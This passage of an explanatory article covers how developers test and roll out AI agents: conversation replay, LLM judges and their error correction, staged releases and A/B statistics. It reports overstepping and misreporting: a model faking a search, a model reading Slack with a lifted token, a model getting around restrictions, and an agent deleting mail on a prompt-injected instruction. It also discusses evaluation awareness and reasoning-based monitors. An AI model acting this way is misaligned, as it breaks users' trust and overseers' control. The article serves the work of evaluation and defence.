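One of those three was harassment, where the developer could have avoided the mistake. The replay undercounted harassment for both versions, giving 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's live rate suggests harassment would fall by a third, while comparing the two replays suggests almost no change, which is much closer to the actual 13% rise. A team that wants to know whether a candidate is better or worse should therefore replay both versions.

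### The calculator miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then acts as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. Researchers later found it by replaying older conversations through GPT-5.1, and the same audit would have caught it before release. A replay can therefore reveal a new fault even if the old model never showed it in the same conversations. This is only one case, though, and the fault was fairly common.

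The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was also for calculator hacking. The forecast was for a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

An error like this can arise because the replay software differs from the live system, or because users have started to send different messages. Once GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, the researchers could separate the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on those as well. Let *F* be the forecast from the old conversations, *S* the rate when the model replays its own conversations, and *L* its live rate. Then

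*L* / *F* = (*L* / *S*) × (*S* / *F*)

The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so it measures the error from the test environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the conversations. That change did not produce an error larger than a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking.

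Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from sampling the model's replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. A company can also check for such problems before a release by replaying the incumbent on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known live rates. If the two differ widely for some kind of misbehavior, the company has little reason to trust its forecast of that misbehavior in the candidate.

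Changes in what users send matter less, but developers can also reduce their effect. Rates of misbehavior varied from week to week even while one model was in use, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Edits to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would probably have given better forecasts.

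### Whether the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Replayed conversations should give fewer clues because real people wrote the messages. To check this, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, which included coding problems, a mathematics exam and tests for scheming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

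The format of the conventional evaluations seems to have revealed that they were tests. The detecting model's reasoning often mentioned exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the reasoning behind the replies for thoughts about grading or oversight. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones. In conventional evaluations, the share ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

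### Replaying the work of a coding agent

Coding agents are harder to replay than chat, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. The developer can't connect an unreleased candidate to the live systems, since it might do the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data or leaking secrets. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results.

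They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- **The record of the original session.** If the candidate repeats a command, it can get the same result as before, including any temporary failure of a service.
- **A copy of the code as it stood at the time.** The simulating model can run the candidate's commands on this copy in an isolated container.
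- **A database of tool calls and results from other sessions.** This shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulating model can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

A judge built on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. Without the four aids, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also making the judge stricter, so a different judge might still be able to tell the two apart.

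Replayed sessions can look real and still contain too much or too little misbehavior, so the researchers checked this separately. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the misbehavior rates roughly matched those in the real ones. Replay is harder when a candidate works very differently from the old model, because the original record contains fewer of the results the candidate needs.

OpenAI now uses replays regularly. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often the new model would produce disallowed content. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that for Astra, its next major model, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Misbehavior counted as serious if a reasonable user would not expect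 it and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages without asking.

The gap between 34 and 73 is probably too large to be due to chance. Both models also worked on the same tasks with the same kind of simulated tools, so errors that affect them equally should largely cancel out. But the total does not show that Astra did worse in at least one respect, receiving more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

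This replay was less convincing than the one in June. The judge picked Astra's simulated session over the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the last figure isn't a strict comparison. Still, the close match that Williams and colleagues found in chat may not hold for agents. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

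### A public substitute for private records

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's recent conversations because those are private, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let the collectors publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough ranking, but a regulator couldn't safely base a decision about one model on it.

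Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the live rate. The replay also produced calculator hacking with GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one. Sheahan and Carroll then hid the models' reasoning from the grader, because outsiders usually can't see it. The average error on the honesty and conduct categories grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

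The forecasts were much less accurate for agent-related misbehavior, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. By one raw measure, errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little agent work. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

A public collection of conversations, such as WildChat, allows comparisons between companies that can't see each other's records. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and both methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and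 Carroll suggest that both methods may partly measure a model's general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### What old conversations leave out

The replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how users react to the new version. If a new refund agent asks more questions than the old one, the developer won't learn whether customers answer them or give up. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but that would bring back the errors of simulated users. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting misbehavior, and customers' patience may depend much more on how a conversation develops.

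The new version also continues conversations that the current version began. Even if it is normally brief and direct, it may copy the style of five long, apologetic replies already in the conversation.

Past conversations are least useful for testing when the new version can do something the old one couldn't. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses for the first time, the records will contain few examples of customers asking it to, and none of customers checking whether the change worked. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar models, so they don't show that the method would still work after a large jump in capability.

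Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method couldn't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The company therefore still uses tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behavior.

The counts also depend on the model's visible reasoning. For example, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning identifies it as false. If a later model leaves this out of its reasoning, the count will fall even if the model misleads people just as often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

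This matters for the Astra results because the monitor judged misbehavior from the models' reasoning, where OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. Highly destructive actions are usually visible in the commands themselves, so the fall in serious flags probably mostly reflects better behavior. The milder flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. Many of these were for overstated confidence or success, and less revealing reasoning could explain more of the improvement there.

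## Scoring transcripts and finding the cause of a failure

Simulation and replay can produce thousands of transcripts overnight, far more than a team can read, so programs and language models do most of the scoring. These automated scorers make mistakes, and even a correct score doesn't explain why a conversation failed, so someone still has to find the cause.

### What each grader can judge

Besides looking for the refund in the payments table, a program can check that the agent called the identity tool before the payment tool. Such checks are fast, cheap and consistent, but they can be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the listed answer was 96.124991…. The model scored 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and ran it in less restrictive software. Anthropic also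 advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't foresee. The refund agent still needs one check on order, because verifying a customer's identity after the payment can't stop the money from going to the wrong person.

Grading tone requires a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades the transcript against a written rubric. With Anthropic's sample rubric for the refund agent, the judge checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide from the teachers of a course for engineers, recommends pass-or-fail grades instead of scores from one to five, because reviewers disagree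 about the difference between a three and a four.

Needless questions are harder to judge. A program can catch the agent asking for an order number the customer has already typed, but it can't tell whether offering a larger size helped a customer whose shoes didn't fit or only delayed the refund. An LLM judge can apply a rule about this, but a person has to choose the rule. hamel.dev suggests reading real conversations before writing a detailed rubric, because people often change their minds about what counts as good once they see examples.

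### Calibrating a judge against people

To calibrate a judge, a developer has it score conversations that people have already labeled and compares the two sets of verdicts. The share on which they agree can be misleading when failures are rare. If 95% of conversations are fine, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

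Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each grader assigned passes and failures at random but at its own overall rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can also measure agreement between two people. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people label 80 test conversations with a coffee company's ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, but chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was only 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. Human labels contain errors too, so it is a good idea to have several people label the same conversations.

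At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues had three analysts label conversations with the bank's card-delivery agent and explain each label. They took the majority label as correct. They then wrote a short prompt for each LLM judge and ran the judges on GPT-4.1-mini. Over about 500 rounds, a program called GEPA had a stronger model use the judge's errors and the analysts' explanations to rewrite the prompt. The table gives each judge's accuracy on conversations GEPA had not used. For comparison, the second column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

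| What the judge checks | More common label | First prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the customer's address | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 51% | 74% | 77% |

With its first prompt, which was about 12 lines long, the address judge failed some conversations in which nobody needed a new card and others in which the customer had only confirmed the address on file. The optimized prompt covered these cases in about 80 lines. However, Nubank had only 90 labeled conversations for this judge and tested it on 30% of them, or 27. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%, so the judge's 89% means it got three more conversations right.

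The delivery-data judge had 816 labeled conversations, and it still reached just 73%. More than one in four of its verdicts was wrong.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the card-reissue judge on seven models. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from a kappa of 0 with the first prompt to 0.745 with the optimized one. The closest pair, GPT-5 and o3, reached 0.950. The initial kappa of 0 arose because GPT-4.1-mini gave every conversation the same label. That is hard to reconcile with the 78% accuracy in the table, since a single label would have been right only about half the time. The size of the improvement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini is therefore doubtful.

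A clearer prompt should make models agree more often because it leaves them less to interpret, but they can agree and still be wrong. If the prompt told them to fail every agent that used the address on file, all seven could make the same mistake. The developer would discover this only by comparing the models' verdicts with people's.

### Faults that span several messages

Some failures don't show in any single reply. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To grade the last reply, a judge has to compare it with an offer from three turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the contents of the cart before and after each turn.

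They report that the agent's automatic release check caught two of nine recurring problems that people found in one batch of conversations, and none of 23 defects in another. But the check ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Among 220 conversations that passed the check, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. Of its 114 notes about the cart or order confirmation, it had labelled 113 "brand voice" because its rubric had no category for such faults.

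The low catch rate is therefore weak evidence about what LLM judges can detect. Adding the missing categories and connecting the judge to the release check would help, but these changes might also block many good conversations. The judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of conversations, while the two people who labeled 80 of them found defects in 19% and 11%. Even allowing for defects the two people missed, many of the judge's notes were probably false alarms.

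### How judge errors distort a failure rate

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient. For that, a developer needs its sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of good conversations it passes).

Suppose both are 0.9 and the refund agent fails 5% of its customers. In 1,000 conversations, the judge flags 45 of the 50 failures and also 95 of the 950 good conversations. It therefore reports a failure rate of 14%, nearly three times the true one. If the developer knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula recovers the truth:

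true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case, (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8, which is 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the distortion can go either way. This judge overstates the failure rate when it is below 50% and understates it when it is above. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the true rate falls from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 18% to 14%. With a judge that was right 73% of the time on good and bad conversations alike, the measured rate would fall from 32% to 29%, which a team could easily mistake for chance.

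The formula doesn't help with a grader that never flags anything, because when the observed rate is zero, it gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues' batch with 23 defects is an example.

The formula also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the conversations people labeled and those it is scoring. A new version of the agent can cause this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

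A developer comparing a new version of an agent with the current one should have people label conversations from both. If the new version writes longer or warmer replies, the judge may make scoring mistakes that it never made with the current version.

### Correcting many scores with a few labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The developer averages the judge's scores over a large set of conversations, then corrects that average using a small random sample that people have labeled:

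estimate = average judge score + average of (human label − judge score) in the sample

Suppose the judge flags 14% of 10,000 conversations. People label a random sample of 200 and find 10 failures, while the judge flagged 28. The judge overcounted by 18 in 200, or nine percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 14% − 9% = 5%. The sample has to be random because if people label only the conversations that the judge flagged, they will never see the failures it missed.

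*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this method gives more precise estimates than the sensitivity and specificity formula in large samples. The developer could also ignore the judge and count the ten failures in 200 labels. The table compares the approximate 95% margins of error for this example, assuming a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9.

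| Method | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5% ± 3.0 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 5% ± 5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% ± 4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the judge weighted | 5% ± 2.6 points |

The judge makes the estimate less precise in the two middle rows because failures are rare and about two thirds of the judge's flags are false alarms. The last row uses PPI++, a later version of the method that adjusts how much weight the judge gets. The best weight here is about 0.3, and the judge improves only a little on the estimate from the 200 labels alone. With a judge that was right 98% of the time, the unweighted method would have a margin of about 2.0 points. A team that has labeled a few hundred conversations should check whether its judge improves the estimate.

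Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity and specificity formula because it still works if the agent's failure rate has changed since people labeled the examples, provided the judge's error rates haven't, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same population of conversations as the scores. But Fiedler's example shows that the formula can be badly wrong when the judge's error rates change. For a release decision, it seems safer to label a new random sample of the candidate's conversations.

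The need for matching data is also why prediction-powered inference alone can't use simulated conversations to estimate how often an agent fails real customers. If people label 200 simulated conversations, their labels correct for the judge's mistakes and give a better estimate of how often the agent fails simulated customers, but they contain no information about how a real customer would have answered the agent. Even perfect grading wouldn't remove the problem Lin and colleagues found, where two versions of an agent end up talking to different simulated people.

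Real responses can correct simulated ones. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) does this for survey answers, using real answers from the same population. To do the same for an agent, a developer would need results from real customers who had used the candidate version, and there are none before release.

### From a score to a cause

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show what to change, so someone has to read transcripts. hamel.dev recommends collecting about 100 varied transcripts and having a person who knows the customers read at least 30 without help. The reader describes in their own words the first thing that went wrong in each. A language model can then search the rest for similar cases, but seeing its suggestions earlier could bias the reader.

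The reader groups the notes into kinds of failure, counts each kind, and keeps reading until new transcripts reveal no new kinds. The notes should include faults unrelated to the model. For example, if the agent says that an order has shipped but has no tool for fetching the tracking link, better instructions won't enable it to provide the link.

One error often causes others, so it's important to find the first wrong step. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong order, quotes the wrong price and then argues with the customer about it. A judge of tone will flag the argument, but the developer needs to fix how the agent picks an order. When there are many failures, the developer can count them in a table with the last successful step in the rows and the first failed step in the columns. In an example on hamel.dev, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, compared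 with two at another point.

The developer then looks for the simplest case that still fails. If a shopping agent misstates the return policy in its fourth reply, the developer can ask about the policy in a new conversation. If the answer is wrong again, the earlier messages aren't needed to cause the error, and the developer can check the policy text and the lookup. If it's right, the developer can replay the original conversation up to the point of failure and remove parts of it until the error disappears.

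Next, the developer changes one thing and reruns the case, much as Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt to see what each one did. After two edits at once, the developer can't tell which one worked, or whether one helped and the other did harm. One successful rerun isn't enough to show that the edit worked. An agent that fails a case a quarter of the time would pass ten trials in a row about 6% of the time even if the edit did nothing. Each trial also needs a clean start. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials.

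### Capability and regression suites

Developers keep two collections of tests. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent often fails, which leaves room to measure improvement. A regression suite contains tasks that it already handles, so the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop means something has broken. Anthropic moves tasks from the first suite to the second once the agent passes them reliably. hamel.dev suggests running an expensive test less often, or retiring it, if the agent always passes, unless the failure it guards against would be serious.

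A failure that a customer reports can become a permanent regression test. If the agent refunded someone twice, for example, the developer removes personal details from the transcript, cuts it to the shortest version that still fails, recreates the order records and writes a check for exactly one refund. The old agent should fail this test at least some of the time, and the repaired one should pass it consistently. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible. When a strong model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

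Teams disagree about whether to write tests before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic recommends building tests for planned abilities before the agent has them. hamel.dev generally advises against this, because nobody can predict most of the ways a language model will fail, but makes an exception for precise rules. A team can test a precise rule such as a refund limit from the first day, but it makes more sense to read some conversations before writing tests for tone or needless questions.

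Complaints usually reveal only one side of a problem. After a customer complains that the agent returned the wrong item without asking, the developer may add ten tests in which it has to ask a question. An agent that questions every customer will pass all ten. The suite also needs tests in which customers have already given all the necessary information, so that any further question counts as a failure. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app. It tested both requests that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Balancing the two took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

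Repeated use makes a test suite less reliable. Each time a developer keeps an edit because the score rose, the agent becomes a little better suited to those particular cases, the simulated customers' habits and the judge's mistakes. This overfitting can also affect a judge's prompt.

Developers usually guard against overfitting by setting aside some cases that they don't use when choosing edits. For a judge, hamel.dev suggests using 10% to 20% of the labeled conversations as examples in the prompt, 40% to 45% for development and the rest for one final test. If the final score is much lower than the development score and the developer makes more changes, the next final test needs new cases. An agent's test suite also needs cases set aside, as well as new failures from live use. Adding these failures changes the suite's difficulty, so the developer should rerun the current agent on the new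 version before comparing it with a candidate.

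## Releasing an agent in stages

A candidate that passes every offline test can still fail real customers, so developers usually give it to a few people first. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a handbook for engineers, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so that 1% of all requests fail while engineers find the fault and withdraw the version. With so few users, however, developers need a long time to detect a small fault.

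### From staff to everyone

The shop's own employees use the new refund agent first. They notice crashes, long waits and plainly wrong answers, and engineers can ask them exactly what they did. Staff use can also reveal behavior that no test covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by employees, it got around restrictions in ways the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. The company turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only minor cases, so OpenAI restored limited access.

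Employees know the refund policy, though, and few of them are angry about a late parcel. Before moving on, the shop should fix every serious fault and make sure staff have been using the same build customers will get.

Next, the candidate can run beside the incumbent. Both versions receive every customer message, but the customer sees only the incumbent's reply. The candidate may look up real orders, but the software blocks its refunds or returns an invented result, because otherwise the shop would pay twice. This is like replaying old conversations, except that the messages are new and the candidate runs on the live system. It shows how fast the candidate is and what it costs under real load. It also avoids the kind of software mismatch that probably spoiled OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking. The shop can count the conversations in which the two versions disagree about a refund and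 have someone read them. This test doesn't show how customers respond to the candidate. The candidate is ready to answer real customers once its speed and error rate are acceptable and a reader has found no serious mistakes among the disagreements.

The shop next releases the agent to volunteers. They know it is unfinished, so they tend to report problems in detail, and they try things nobody planned for. But people who sign up for an early version are probably keener and more skilled than the average customer, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to everyone else's. The shop can move on when new reports are rare and mostly minor.

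At about 1% of traffic, the shop assigns ordinary customers to the candidate at random, which allows the first fair comparison with the current agent. Large faults should appear within days as a jump in errors, handovers or repeat contacts. Google recommends using perhaps a dozen measures at most, because each one needs a threshold and can cause false alarms, and favouring those that reflect problems users would notice. It also warns against switching everyone over and comparing the weeks before and after, since other things may have changed in the meantime. The trial should include busy hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load. The shop can include more customers if no measure has worsened beyond the limit set in advance.

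Shares of 5%, 25% and 50% reveal smaller differences and provide enough data to look separately at customers who write in another language or buy a particular product. They also reveal side effects on measures the change wasn't meant to improve. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch because such a measure, like session length or the crash rate, would have got worse. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, no offline evaluation had flagged those regressions. The percentage may be quite different for a refund agent, since most music software is not an agent, but the shop should expect some surprises even this late.

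After full release, the shop should keep the old version ready to restore, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. It can also leave a small random group on the old version for a few weeks to detect slow effects, such as customers who stop returning.

### Widening what the agent may do

Developers can expand an agent's powers in stages, as well as its audience. The refund agent might begin by only reading orders and drafting replies. Later it could propose refunds for an employee to approve, and eventually pay small ones alone. The approval stage helps developers judge whether the agent is ready to act alone, because each proposal an employee rightly rejects is a mistake it would have made without review. If employees reject none of the first 300 proposed refunds, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. That assumes employees check each one, and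 they may stop reading the proposals after approving hundreds of correct ones.

Anthropic released its browser agent in stages. The agent reads web pages, clicks and fills in forms using a person's logins. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. In one test, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking the user.

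Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the agent's first release, in August 2025, to 1,000 Max plan subscribers. The agent had to ask before publishing anything, buying anything or sharing personal data. Users decided which sites it could open, and Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services. An experimental mode let the agent take most actions without asking. Anthropic tested that mode with 123 attacks from 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

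The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He noted that Anthropic didn't recommend the experimental mode and that the default settings involved the user much more. The 11.2% is the success rate of deliberate attacks, so it doesn't mean that one task in nine went wrong.

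In November 2025, Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on the Max plan. By then, an automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and Anthropic still described a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. In 2026, it released the agent on all paid plans. By default, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) now compares each action with what the user asked for, then approves or blocks it. Users can go back to approving actions themselves.

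The reported attack success rates are hard to compare because the attacks changed too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a newer test with stronger attacks from professional security testers. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded. The stronger attacks probably explain much of the gap between 1.4% and 16.7%, though differences in grading and in the model's settings may explain part of it. With the current safeguards, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic also retired its original test because the newest models resisted every attack in it. A developer who wants to give an agent more freedom should find new attacks first, since a good score on old ones may only show that the agent has learned to resist them.

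The general release made the agent available to more people and expanded its powers at the same time, which can make a new problem harder to trace. Anthropic had reduced that risk by also using automatic approval in Claude Code. *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company extended this feature in Claude Code to Pro plan subscribers.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

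A shop that assigns customers at random can estimate in advance how much data it needs. For a success rate *p* and a smallest important change *d*, the number of conversations for each version is roughly

*n* = 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

*How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) recommends this rule. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size *d* and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023). The gap between two measured success rates has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and to meet both requirements the real change has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that error. Solving for *n* gives a factor of 2 × 2.8² ≈ 15.7, which the rule rounds up to 16.

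If the incumbent succeeds 80% of the time, the shop needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² = 25,600 conversations for each version to detect a change of one percentage point. The table shows how long it takes to collect them when the candidate gets 1% of traffic and the shop compares it with an equal-sized group on the incumbent.

| Smallest change to detect | Conversations per version | Time with 100,000 conversations a day | Time with 10,000 a day |
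|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 26 days | 256 days |
| 2 points | 6,400 | 6 days | 64 days |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 1 day | 10 days |
| 10 points | 256 | 6 hours | 3 days |

The larger shop can finish sooner, without exposing more customers to the candidate, by comparing the candidate with the incumbent on all of the remaining 99% of traffic. The incumbent's rate then has almost no sampling error, so the candidate needs only about 12,900 conversations, or 13 days. Giving the candidate half of all traffic would produce enough data in about half a day, but the shop should still run the test for a full week because weekend customers may differ.

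These figures are accurate only if each conversation is separate evidence. Three conversations with one customer about the same parcel provide less information than conversations with three different customers. The shop should therefore assign each customer to one version and allow for a somewhat longer test.

After one day at 1%, with 1,000 conversations on each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 3.5 points, so the candidate could be three points worse even if the dashboard shows no significant change. Data from this stage is more useful for finding new kinds of failure. If the candidate pays twice in one conversation out of 1,000, three days of data would give a 95% chance of including at least one case, and one case is enough to start an investigation.

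### Checking results every day

Few teams will wait 26 days without checking the results. The measured gap between two versions varies randomly, so each check is another chance for it to cross the significance threshold. With 26 daily checks, the risk of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to roughly a quarter. Miller gives the example of a new logo that has no effect. A team that checks after each of 150 visitors and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find an effect 26.1% of the time. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone prepared to continue indefinitely is certain to find a false effect eventually.

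Checking results early does no harm if the team still waits for its planned sample size, but customers would then keep using a harmful version for weeks. Sequential tests require stronger evidence so that a team can act on early results. A group sequential test divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm among the planned checks, usually leaving most of it for the later ones. An always-valid test allows any number of checks and has no fixed end.

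Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compared sequential tests in simulated experiments with 14 checks. Group sequential tests detected a real effect 90% to 93% of the time when the team had planned the right sample size, and always-valid tests did so 67% to 72% of the time. The always-valid tests were stricter than necessary, with false alarms in about 1% of experiments. With group sequential tests, false alarms rose to 7% when an experiment ran well past its planned size. For a shop that analyzes results once a day and can predict its traffic, the group sequential test is probably the better choice. Spotify estimates that it adds only a few percent to the largest sample an experiment might need, while an always-valid test can add 50%.

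A third design can also stop when a change looks too small to matter. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (Ho and Thomas, 2026) describes the version used at the software company Atlassian. After each day's data, the test compares the possibility that the candidate made no difference with the possibility that it raised or lowered the measure by the smallest amount the team cares about. If the data is 16 times as likely under a change, the test stops and reports a change. It also stops if the data is about 4.75 times as likely under no difference. Otherwise it continues, up to a maximum size.

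For the refund agent and a one-point change, this test would require a measured gap of about 4.8 points after 2,560 conversations per version and about 1.4 points after 12,800. An ordinary test would require only 2.2 and 1.0 points, which is why checking it repeatedly gives misleading results.

In 46 experiments at Atlassian, the test needed a median of 45.5% less data than a fixed plan would have. It stopped 38 of the experiments because a worthwhile effect looked unlikely. Ten experiments needed more data than the fixed plan, up to 3.4 times as much. Ho and Thomas can't say how many of the 46 decisions were wrong, because nobody knows the true effects.

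### The Claude Code episode

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default thinking effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
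| Instruction limiting the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change because the program sometimes took so long at high effort that it appeared frozen. The company misjudged how users would weigh that delay against better work.

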